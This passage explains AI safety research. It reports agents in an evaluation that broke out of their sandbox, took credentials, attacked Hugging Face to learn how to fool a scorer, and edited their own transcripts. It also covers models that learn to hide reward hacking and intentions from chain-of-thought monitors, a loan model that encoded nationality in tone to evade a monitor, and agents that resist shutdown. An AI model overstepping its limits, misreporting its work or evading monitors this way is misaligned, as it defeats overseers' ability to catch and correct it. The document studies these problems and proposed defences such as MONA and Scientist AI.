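Within hours, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting the programs. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for this reason, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs there, and that stealing answers was a lesser motive.

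The agents' actions form a chain of instrumental subgoals: get credentials, use them to reach private data, learn about the scorer from the data, and use that knowledge to pass the test. The plan also rested on a false belief. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents expected, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

The coordination was extensive, though often clumsy. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and METR estimates that it issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agent runs that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this agent. The agents developed conventions for holding or vetoing each other's actions. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds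 to veto a high-stakes proposal and went ahead when none replied.

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined it. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and they were generally inclined to help their peers.

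The agents wrote down much of what a monitor would need. However, OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on these evaluations, according to Diario TI. When the company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this result, and an incident is easier to catch when the monitor's designers have already studied it.

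In this incident, reading one agent's steps together might not have been enough to see the whole project. One agent's transcript might show it accepting a request to look for credentials, while the reason for the request was in messages between other agents. A monitor would have to read the message board as well as the individual transcripts.

#### What remained uncertain

METR had too much material to read by hand, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. The analysis agents made errors that METR missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. METR found no specific case of an analysis agent lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

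The records also had gaps. METR estimates that they covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and found that some agents had altered small parts of their transcripts. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine, so we don't know what they would have done with their findings.

Some questions about the agents' motives also remain open. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had encouraged the agents to collaborate in certain cases, and that they may have treated assignments from other agents as legitimate instructions. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The evidence for planning towards a shared subgoal is strong, but it doesn't show that the agents had any lasting goal beyond passing their test.

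### When training penalises visible bad intentions

If a monitor can find bad intentions in a model's reasoning, developers could also use it in training to lower the reward whenever it finds them. Baker and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, for example by making a program's tests pass without writing working code.

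Researchers first used GPT-4o to monitor a stronger reasoning model on coding tasks. The monitor caught far more reward hacking when it could read the model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs. The researchers then made the monitor's judgement part of the reward. A little of this pressure improved the model's behaviour, but under too much, the model still cheated at a significant rate and no longer revealed its intention.

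The result makes sense given what the training rewards. A model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and the second option earns a higher reward if cheating still earns points.

Google reports a similar effect in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). In a small training run where the reward depended partly on the model's reasoning, the share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent.

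If there were 100 hacks at the start and the number also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end, but the number mentioned in the reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the mentioned hacks would think the model was cheating slightly less. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is evidence that the pressure caused the change. The run was small, though, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

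In the Hugging Face records, the agents were very interested in changing the record of their actions but apparently not their written reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read both. METR suggests this might be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models had no reason to worry about who reads them. It also offers other explanations, such as what the agents had read about scorers.

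Training could also push in the opposite direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. They use *mutual information*, which measures how much uncertainty about one thing disappears once we know another. With $X$ for the prompt, $C$ for the chain of thought and $Y$ for the output, a standard form is

$$I(C;Y\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,C)$$

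where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty. If the prompt leaves an even chance that a model will cheat, and its reasoning settles the question, the reasoning provides one bit of information about whether it will cheat.

This reward needs no monitor and no labelled examples of bad behaviour, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But the reward can miss plans, because a sentence like "Now I'll create a group of reviewers" predicts the next action perfectly without revealing what the group is for.

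### GPT-6 Astra and the trend since

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models were bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should look like. The company found this reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning text can't easily keep a plan out of that text.

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The trade publication Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as saying that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's across most output lengths. The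 standard tests measure how much incriminating information about misbehaviour the reasoning contains. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card as reporting results both with and without incentives to evade the monitor. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when told to. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this in some tests.

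A model can be harder to monitor without being more likely to misbehave. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, and OpenAI considers Astra the better aligned of the two. But if the flags depended partly on the written reasoning, a model that wrote less incriminating text would get fewer of them even if it behaved no better.

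Part of the concern is about Astra's design, which reportedly uses a *looped transformer*. This passes information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next token, which lets it do more reasoning steps internally. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. They weren't necessarily worried about its effect on Astra itself.

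OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes of the trend. It tracks what models can do without a chain of thought and how well they can control the one they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. However, Inc. Russia reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

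The first of these proxies matters most for long plans. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had already argued that before developers rely on monitoring as evidence of safety, they need to know which dangerous abilities a model has without its chain of thought. A high score for control would matter less if the model still had to write out any plan complicated enough to cause serious harm.

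Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor catch violations. In a simulation by AISI, GPT-6.2 Astra examined records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that it missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference. A plausible justification in the reasoning may have led the monitor to classify the action as acceptable. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would undermine the assumption in our two-monitor calculation that their mistakes are unrelated.

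In other tests, including those by Baker and colleagues, access to the reasoning helped monitors. A developer could have one monitor judge the actions before it sees any explanation and have another read the reasoning. The developer would then investigate if either raised an alarm. This would prevent a persuasive explanation from overriding a suspicion based on the actions, but it would also produce more false alarms.

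## Can training keep a model from making long-range plans?

A monitor can find a bad plan only once a model has started to make it. Developers could also change training so that it doesn't reward such plans. In *myopic training*, only the immediate reward reinforces an action. On its own, this could produce models that neglect the future, so the main proposal adds an overseer, a person or another AI system, who judges how useful each action looks for later steps.

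### How a later reward reaches an earlier action

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. Its credit is the *discounted return*:

$$G_i=\sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}r_j=r_i+\gamma r_{i+1}+\gamma^2r_{i+2}+\dots$$

Here $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, and $T$ is the last step. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Training makes actions with higher returns more likely.

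Suppose the agent that moves a company's records to a new database works in two steps. It first writes a check for the copied records, and a reviewer scores the check. It then copies the records and earns more reward if more of them pass. A thorough check earns 0.3, and the copy then earns 0.6 because the check finds some damaged records. A lax check, which only confirms that each record exists, earns 0.1, but every record passes it, so the copy earns 1.0.

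With $\gamma=1$, the thorough check has a return of $0.3+0.6=0.9$ and the lax check $0.1+1.0=1.1$. Training therefore favours the lax check, although the reviewer liked it less. The agent can learn this trick without thinking of it in advance. If it writes a lax check by chance in some runs, the higher return reinforces that behaviour.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) define a *multi-step reward hack* in *MONA* as an undesired strategy that gets a high return from at least two steps, each necessary and none sufficient by itself. They expect such hacks to be harder to detect than single bad actions, partly because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones.

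### MONA

MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It trains each action on the reward for that step alone:

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s_i,a_i)=r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The immediate reward $r^I$ measures what the action $a_i$ achieves right away in situation $s_i$. The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects, which the overseer must make without seeing what the action leads to. To apply the method, developers can cut each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward, and use a standard training algorithm.

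In the database example, the reviewer's score serves as the approval. The agent's first action earns 0.3 for a thorough check and 0.1 for a lax one, so training favours the thorough check. The copy still earns a reward at the second step, but that reward doesn't count towards the first action. The measured total is 0.9 instead of 1.1, but the company gets a check that finds damaged records. This works even if the reviewer doesn't discover the trick, as long as they score the lax check slightly lower.

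A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, one approved step at a time. For instance, it can learn to reserve disk space before copying the records, because a reviewer can see why that helps. MONA keeps foresight that comes from the reward, which a person designed, and removes foresight that comes from optimisation, which may discover strategies that nobody understands. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah draw this distinction in a companion post, also called *MONA*.

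Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about incentives, using a diagram of causes and effects to trace the paths from an action to the rewards it is trained on. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, these paths run through every later state and reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the paths end at the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. The theorem describes the behavior that training rewards, but a trained network may not behave that way.

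### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the main comparisons, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether they credited earlier actions for later rewards.

#### Writing tests for one's own code

In the coding experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it.

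Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a function that counts items in a list, it might test only an empty list and write code that always returns zero. It earned high measured reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. The experiment ran each method ten times. The model tried trivial tests during training under both methods, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them.

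In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the MONA paper's main contributors, why the MONA agent didn't also write trivial tests, since those are still correct. Lindner said that the scoring model probably gave slightly higher scores to more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner thinks human reviewers would have a similar preference, which is plausible for test writing. But his explanation makes the result less general, because MONA removes the later reward for bad tests without adding a reward for good ones. If the overseer scores both kinds equally, which kind the model writes depends on its existing habits.

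#### Loan decisions with a hidden signal

In the loan experiment, the same model summarised an invented loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention or hint of it in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

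Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored above this limit while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. For a Welsh teacher with an income of \$61,468 and expenses of \$61,113, it described the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it warned about the extremely low margin. Both summaries contained the same facts, and neither mentioned nationality.

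To confirm that the model used nationality, the researchers changed it in the applications but kept the expected answers the same. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score, which had risen to roughly the 0.4 limit during training, hardly changed. Each method had five runs. This is the most useful of the three results for monitoring, because the ordinary model learned to evade a monitor without anyone suggesting a code.

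#### Blocking the camera

The camera experiment used a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned one point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, so the episode ended when a camera detected a box going in. But the agent could push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole.

Here the researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did the intended task. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers changed the grid so that the agent needed more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons became safe. Developers wouldn't normally know how many steps a hack needs, though, so they would have to guess cautiously.

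The researchers then added random noise to the approval. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking. The approval came from a calculated solution to the intended task, so the overseer in effect knew the right answer before the noise was added. A human overseer of a difficult project wouldn't have that advantage.

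In a further test with a small neural network, the researchers began MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the training replaced this hack with the intended behaviour. So MONA can remove an existing hack as well as steer exploration away from one. But the network was far too simple to reason about its own training, so we can learn little from this test about whether MONA could change a model that does.

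### What depends on the overseer

A MONA agent can do better than its overseer, because judging an action is often easier than thinking of it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals an expert's true chances of success after each action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent performs at least as well as the expert. If the approval is based on the best possible policy instead, the agent is optimal. In practice, the overseer's foresight limits what the agent can learn.

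The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made it difficult or impossible to learn. Filan isn't sure. He points out that Lee took the move seriously and that commentators seemed to follow the idea. Some other computer-discovered moves make sense to people only after they look about ten moves ahead. Lindner accepts that MONA would miss some exceptional moves but thinks it could still produce clearly superhuman play. Filan proposed training a Go program with a strong amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to see how well it could play. This would be a good test of how much performance MONA gives up, since Go has an exact measure of success.

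Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for early-2025 systems. They advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first, and expected MONA to be useful when undetected hacks became more dangerous. The attack on Hugging Face eighteen months later makes the problem more urgent, but we don't know how training produced that behaviour, so we can't say whether MONA would have prevented it.

#### When approval uses real outcomes

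Letting someone finish the task and seeing how it turns out would improve the overseer's foresight, but in the database example it would also restore the incentive for the lax check. Suppose a fixed copy of the agent did the copying after each kind of check, and its score served as the approval. The thorough check would then earn $0.3+0.6$ and the lax check $0.1+1.0$, the same returns as under ordinary reinforcement learning.

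In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model make the decision from each summary and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, and the decision-maker responded to it even though it had stayed frozen throughout training.

Forecasts can cause the same problem. If a prediction market supplies the approval, traders may notice that a summary will lead to a high score without asking whether the method is acceptable. Filan thinks the danger comes from an overseer who can tell that a plan will succeed but not that it uses bad means. For example, the overseer might see that a company structure set up by an agent will make a profit, but not foresee the sketchy business practices behind it. Lindner expects this combination to be unusual when a person thinks the plan through, but agrees that it could happen with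 a prediction market.

#### Exploits within one step

MONA doesn't address hacks that need only one step. In the coding experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed each test input with the expected answer, which passes the tests without solving the problem. The penalty for long code limited this. *Sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, is another one-step hack.

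Lindner argues that a model has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten, but this depends on what counts as a step. If an agent can write and run a whole program in one step, the overseer has to find any plan hidden in the program. If each step is a single mouse click, the overseer can check it easily but may have trouble judging its value. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that the overseer can evaluate accurately, and they expect that choice to become a strong constraint for more capable systems.

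#### A model that already has plans

A model can learn to plan in pretraining, before MONA training begins. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that a policy can do very well under myopic training and still plan far ahead to win approval. Filan describes Ngo's example of an AI system writing a book. A reader approves the first paragraph because they imagine enjoying the finished book, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI.

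Lindner agrees that such a policy could be optimal under MONA, but he replies that training is unlikely to find it, because training moves in small steps and each step has to look good to the overseer. This is a reasonable answer for a strategy that an agent would have to discover through training. It is weaker for a model that already has a long-range goal and understands how its trainers score it, since that model could choose its actions to win approval and keep the goal.

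The companion post contains a similar concession. An agent might reason about its own situation and choose a single action that commits it to pursuing its own goals later, and those goals may differ from the reward. Farquhar and colleagues say that reinforcement learning under MONA gives agents no incentive to do this but might still select for agents inclined to do it. None of their experiments began with a model that had such a goal.

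### Replications so far

The language-model experiments are hard to repeat exactly because the original team moved on to other work soon after publication and its training procedure for Gemini includes proprietary details.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reanalyzes the original team's released data from the camera gridworld. In those data, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases, and the MONA agent never did. These results match the published claim, but the analysis did not repeat the training at the original scale.

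The new part of the study replaced perfect approval with a learned estimate. Heath trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% in the released MONA data.

This is weak evidence about safety, because an agent that usually fails at everything has few chances to hack. The learned-approval runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges these problems and suggests that longer training might restore the intended behaviour or bring the hacking back, but there is little evidence for either yet.

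### Other ways to limit long-range planning

Some other proposals also limit how the future can influence an agent, but they act on different parts of the system.

| Method | What it restricts | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| MONA | Training signal | One-step exploits and goals the model already has |
| Low discount factor | Training signal | Plans with a large enough later reward |
| Short training episodes | Training signal | Goals that reach beyond the episode |
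| Planner that looks only $N$ steps ahead | Search | Actions that pay off soon and do lasting harm |
| Preferences only between runs of equal length | Preferences | Long plans of any other kind |

#### Discounting

Lowering the discount factor reduces the credit an action gets for later rewards. In the database example, the two checks have equal returns at $\gamma=0.5$. At 0.4, the thorough check has the higher return, $0.3+0.4\times0.6=0.54$ against 0.50 for the lax one. But if passing the lax check were worth two points instead of one, its return would be 0.9, again higher than the thorough check's. With any discount factor above zero, a large enough later reward can outweigh the discount.

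Farquhar and colleagues prefer a fixed cutoff that counts only rewards within $M$ steps. When $M$ is greater than one, rewards beyond the cutoff can still influence the agent's current action, because its next action depends partly on them and the current action may take that next action into account. A longer horizon doesn't always bring more reward. In a small example Farquhar and colleagues constructed, an agent that looked one step ahead earned 91 points and an agent that looked two steps ahead earned −91.

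#### Why short episodes don't guarantee short-range goals

An *episode* is one complete run of a task during training, from its start to its last reward. If episodes last an hour, a reward from the next day can't reinforce an action, but the model could still learn goals that extend beyond the next hour.

A short episode can reward long-range thinking. If a model writes a five-year plan for a warehouse and a grader scores it immediately, the episode has only one step. Training will still improve the model's ability to think five years ahead, because the grader rewards plans that seem likely to work.

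The model's goal may also extend beyond the episode. Two models might both write thorough checks, the first only to get a good score today, and the second to avoid being replaced, because its goal is for the company to keep using it for years. They take the same actions and earn the same rewards, so training can't favor the first. The difference might appear only later, when the second model gets a chance to make itself harder to replace. The agent that learned to reach red objects instead of doors likewise learned to pursue something other than what its reward measured.

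Farquhar and colleagues expect hidden long-range strategies to reduce the agent's short-term reward, in which case myopic training would discourage them. But a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to act on its plan loses no short-term reward by waiting.

Episodes can also be less separate than their designers intended. In OpenAI's July evaluation, agents left messages for each other in a shared software store. If files or messages carry over from one episode to the next, a model that already has a long-range goal can prepare for later episodes, even though training never rewarded it for doing so.

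#### Holtman's short-horizon planner

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes a design for hypothetical future agents that limits the search itself. The agent learns a model of the world and uses it to build an imaginary version that ends after $N$ steps. It finds the best policy for that version, takes that policy's first action in the real world and then plans again. The agent can run indefinitely, but it never calculates results more than $N$ steps ahead.

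Holtman argues that an agent that plans only $N$ steps ahead will never invest in new capabilities that take longer than that to pay off, which makes its actions easier to oversee. Mistakes in how its reward function values the distant future also have no immediate effect. And if people had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short-sightedness.

Limiting how far ahead a model plans can keep it from reaching a distant goal. The exit in our maze is five moves from the entrance, so a searcher that looks only four moves ahead would have no basis for choosing a direction. It would need some reward along the way, much as a MONA agent needs approval. The limit also doesn't restrict how long an action's effects last. An agent with a one-hour horizon might delete a company's only backup if that freed some disk space within the hour.

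A programmer sets $N$ directly, so this limit doesn't depend on what the agent learns from its rewards. However, it requires a separate search procedure whose depth the programmer can set. Ordinary language models don't have one, and any search they do is spread through their activations and written reasoning.

#### Thornley's same-length preferences

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes a way to stop agents from resisting shutdown without making them short-sighted. The method trains agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a *trajectory* is everything that happens until the agent shuts down.

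If the database agent will run until five o'clock either way, it can prefer finishing the job to leaving it half done. But it has no preference between a trajectory that ends at five and one that ends at nine. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer trajectory if we made it even slightly better, whereas an agent with POST (preferences only between same-length trajectories) would still have no preference. Thornley, Roman and colleagues argue in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) that such an agent would plausibly not use resources to change how long it runs, and so wouldn't use them to resist shutdown.

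Thornley's earlier essay *The Shutdown Problem* suggests training these preferences by giving agents less reward when they repeatedly choose trajectories of the same length. For a simplified example, suppose an agent earns one point for doing as well as possible in the time available, and each repeat of a length multiplies the reward by 0.9. Two long trajectories then earn 1.9 points, while a long one and a short one earn 2. The agent earns the most by varying the length and doing as well as possible at each length.

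The proposal targets one step in the argument for limiting planning, the claim that a planner has a reason to avoid shutdown. An agent with POST could predict that shutdown would keep it from reaching its goal and still have no preference for running longer. But this depends on whether training instils the preferences, and a model that varies its run length in training may have learned that behaviour without the preferences.

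Even if the training works, it does not prevent other long-range plans. The agent could still prepare for a result a thousand steps away if the alternatives lasted equally long. It could also write the lax check, because moving the records takes two steps with either check.

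## Can planning be limited by design or while the model runs?

MONA and same-length preferences both rely on training an agent, and that training may not work as intended. Developers could instead build a system that only makes predictions, limit how strongly a system optimises, or restrict an agent while it runs.

### A predictor that doesn't act

Bengio and colleagues call their alternative to AI agents *Scientist AI*. They argue that a system needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger. Scientist AI is designed to be intelligent but have no goals. It also has almost no affordances, because it can only output probabilities.

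Scientist AI has two parts. The *world model* generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and weights each theory by how well it fits and how short it is. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its starting weight. The *inference machine*, a neural network, answers questions by averaging over the theories. Suppose two theories explain a chemical plant's records equally well and have the same weight. Under one, opening a certain valve is harmless, and under the other, it has a 40% chance of causing a fire. The inference machine would put the chance of a fire at 20%. An ordinary network could learn only the first theory and report almost no risk.

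A language model trained to continue human text learns to imitate people, including people who lie or want to protect themselves. Scientist AI would instead receive, for example, a record that someone wrote "the valve is safe". To explain why they wrote that, it would have to estimate several unknowns, including whether the valve is safe. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, compares this to training a psychologist instead of an actor.

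*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the rule for training. Developers train the predictor on a fixed dataset and never reward it, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after people use its predictions. The predictor can learn that a rumour would cause a bank run, but training gives it no incentive to cause one.

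The predictor's most immediate use would be as a guardrail on agents. When an agent proposes an action, the predictor estimates the probability that the action would cause harm under any plausible reading of the safety rules, and software blocks the action if that probability is too high. Bengio points out that this requires good predictions but no goals. He thinks existing monitors are too weak to keep up with very capable agents, and that a monitor as capable as those agents might deceive us if it were also an agent.

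#### When a program acts on the predictions

A predictor can become part of an agent. Suppose a developer writes a short program for the database migration. The program lists possible actions, queries the predictor for the probability that each will get the job done by five o'clock, carries out the action with the highest probability, and includes the result in its next query. Together, the program and the predictor perform all four steps of consequentialist planning.

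If the predictor estimates that asking the manager to approve the deletion has a 90% chance of success and changing the approval rule has a 97% chance, the program will change the rule. This can happen even if both estimates are accurate and the predictor has no goal.

Bengio and colleagues raise this objection and accept that users could build such a loop deliberately or by accident. They propose having a second copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers and block any that pose an unacceptable risk. In our example, it might estimate a 95% chance that changing the rule would remove the manager's control, and block the change. They add that technical measures won't be enough without laws and international agreements.

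In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also put any agency the system needs into ordinary code that people can inspect, which is an improvement on a goal hidden in a network's weights. As with Holtman's planner, a programmer could set how far ahead the loop searches. But the paper's safety argument doesn't cover agents built around the predictor. Their safety depends on the guardrail, which depends on someone having described the harm it should look for. Bengio and colleagues concede that writing a description able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

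Predictions can also change the world without a loop. If a predictor publishes a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers may stay calm, and the forecast will be accurate. If it publishes 80%, they may withdraw their money and make that forecast accurate too. A predictor that could choose between the two answers would have some influence over whether the bank fails.

The 2025 proposal is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, though publishing that forecast could make it wrong. In the 2026 version, the surrounding software uses explicit rules to choose between self-consistent answers.

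#### What the proof covers

The 2026 paper tries to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, even by accident. It groups possible predictors into bands with similar training scores. Its main bound is

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous one is at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and the paper doesn't measure either quantity.

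The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because a predictor could cause a carefully planned disaster only by underestimating harm in many answers that fit together, which random errors would rarely do. This argument doesn't apply to a disaster that needs only one bad answer. The paper also leaves out deliberate misuse, groups of predictors that interact, and mistakes caused by missing data.

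Its formal version of the training rule also has a gap. In the paper's example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor that fully satisfied the rule could still always push the number towards zero. The rule requires it to push equally hard towards a number and its negative, which prevents it from always pushing towards 5 but has no effect when the target is zero.

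The guardrail can also withhold harmless answers. It compares the *log-odds* of harm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ for a probability $p$, with and without the answer. An answer that raises the risk from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70, and one that raises it from one in a million to two in a million increases them by 0.69. A cutoff of 0.5 would block both, although the second adds very little risk. Withholding an answer could also be dangerous in an emergency, and the paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

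#### What exists so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It specifies what the system for labelling the training data must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers have tried its methods for inferring theories only in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than leading models.

LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, has the immediate goal of building a guardrail that it can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The short-term plan in the 2025 proposal is to fine-tune an existing language model for this job. Such a guardrail could be useful, but it would start from a model that learned by imitating people, which the long-term design tries to avoid. Good test results for the guardrail would therefore be only weak evidence for the full proposal.

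LawZero claims Scientist AI has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is true of its predictions, users would lose the work an agent could do for them. Scientist AI could suggest the experiment most likely to distinguish between two theories, but people or other machines would have to run it. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls, which seems sensible given how much the proof leaves out.

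### Limiting how hard a system optimises

A maximiser picks the highest-scoring action it can find. If the scoring has a flaw, that action may exploit it. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, reduces this risk by choosing at random from a set of high-scoring actions.

A quantilizer starts with a *base distribution* of actions that we consider fairly safe, such as the migration plans that experienced database administrators would write. It ranks these actions by score and keeps the highest-scoring ones that together make up a fraction $q$ of the total probability (the top tenth if $q=0.1$). Then it picks one of them at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

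Let $p(a)$ be the base probability of action $a$. The quantilizer gives an action either no probability or its base probability divided by $q$ (an action on the borderline gets something in between), so

$$p_q(a)\le\frac{p(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_q}[c]=\sum_a p_q(a)\,c(a)\le\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]$$

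With $q=0.1$, the expected cost is at most ten times that of the base distribution. Suppose one in 1,000 plans from the base distribution would cause \$1 million of damage and the rest are harmless, so the average cost is \$1,000. If the harmful plans all score in the top tenth, they make up one in 100 of the plans there, and the expected cost is \$10,000. A maximiser might pick a harmful plan every time, which would cost \$1 million. The bound is valuable because it also holds for harms that the developers didn't think of.

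A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution. If careful administrators have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a quantilizer based on their behavior with $q=0.1$ may have a one-in-100,000 chance. The quantilizer also has to choose whole plans. If it chooses each step separately with $q=0.1$, a harmful plan that needs three particular steps can become up to 1,000 times as likely.

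A quantilizer limits how selective the system is but not how far ahead it plans, so it can choose a very long plan if the base distribution contains one. A larger $q$ makes the results safer but more ordinary, and therefore less useful. At any $q$, the system can't choose a plan outside the base distribution, however good that plan is.

#### Staying close to a base model

Developers use a related limit when they train language models with reinforcement learning. They penalise the new policy $\pi$ for moving away from a base model $\beta$ that learned to predict human text. The distance is the *KL divergence*:

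$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

The KL divergence of a policy $\pi$ from its base distribution $\beta$ measures, in *nats*, how much evidence $\pi$'s actions give, on average, that they came from $\pi$ and not $\beta$. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$ is at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats from its base distribution. A KL penalty works more gradually. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each output's base probability by the exponential of its reward and then rescales the results. The penalty therefore sets no fixed cap, like the quantilizer's $1/q$, on the factor by which an output's probability can increase.

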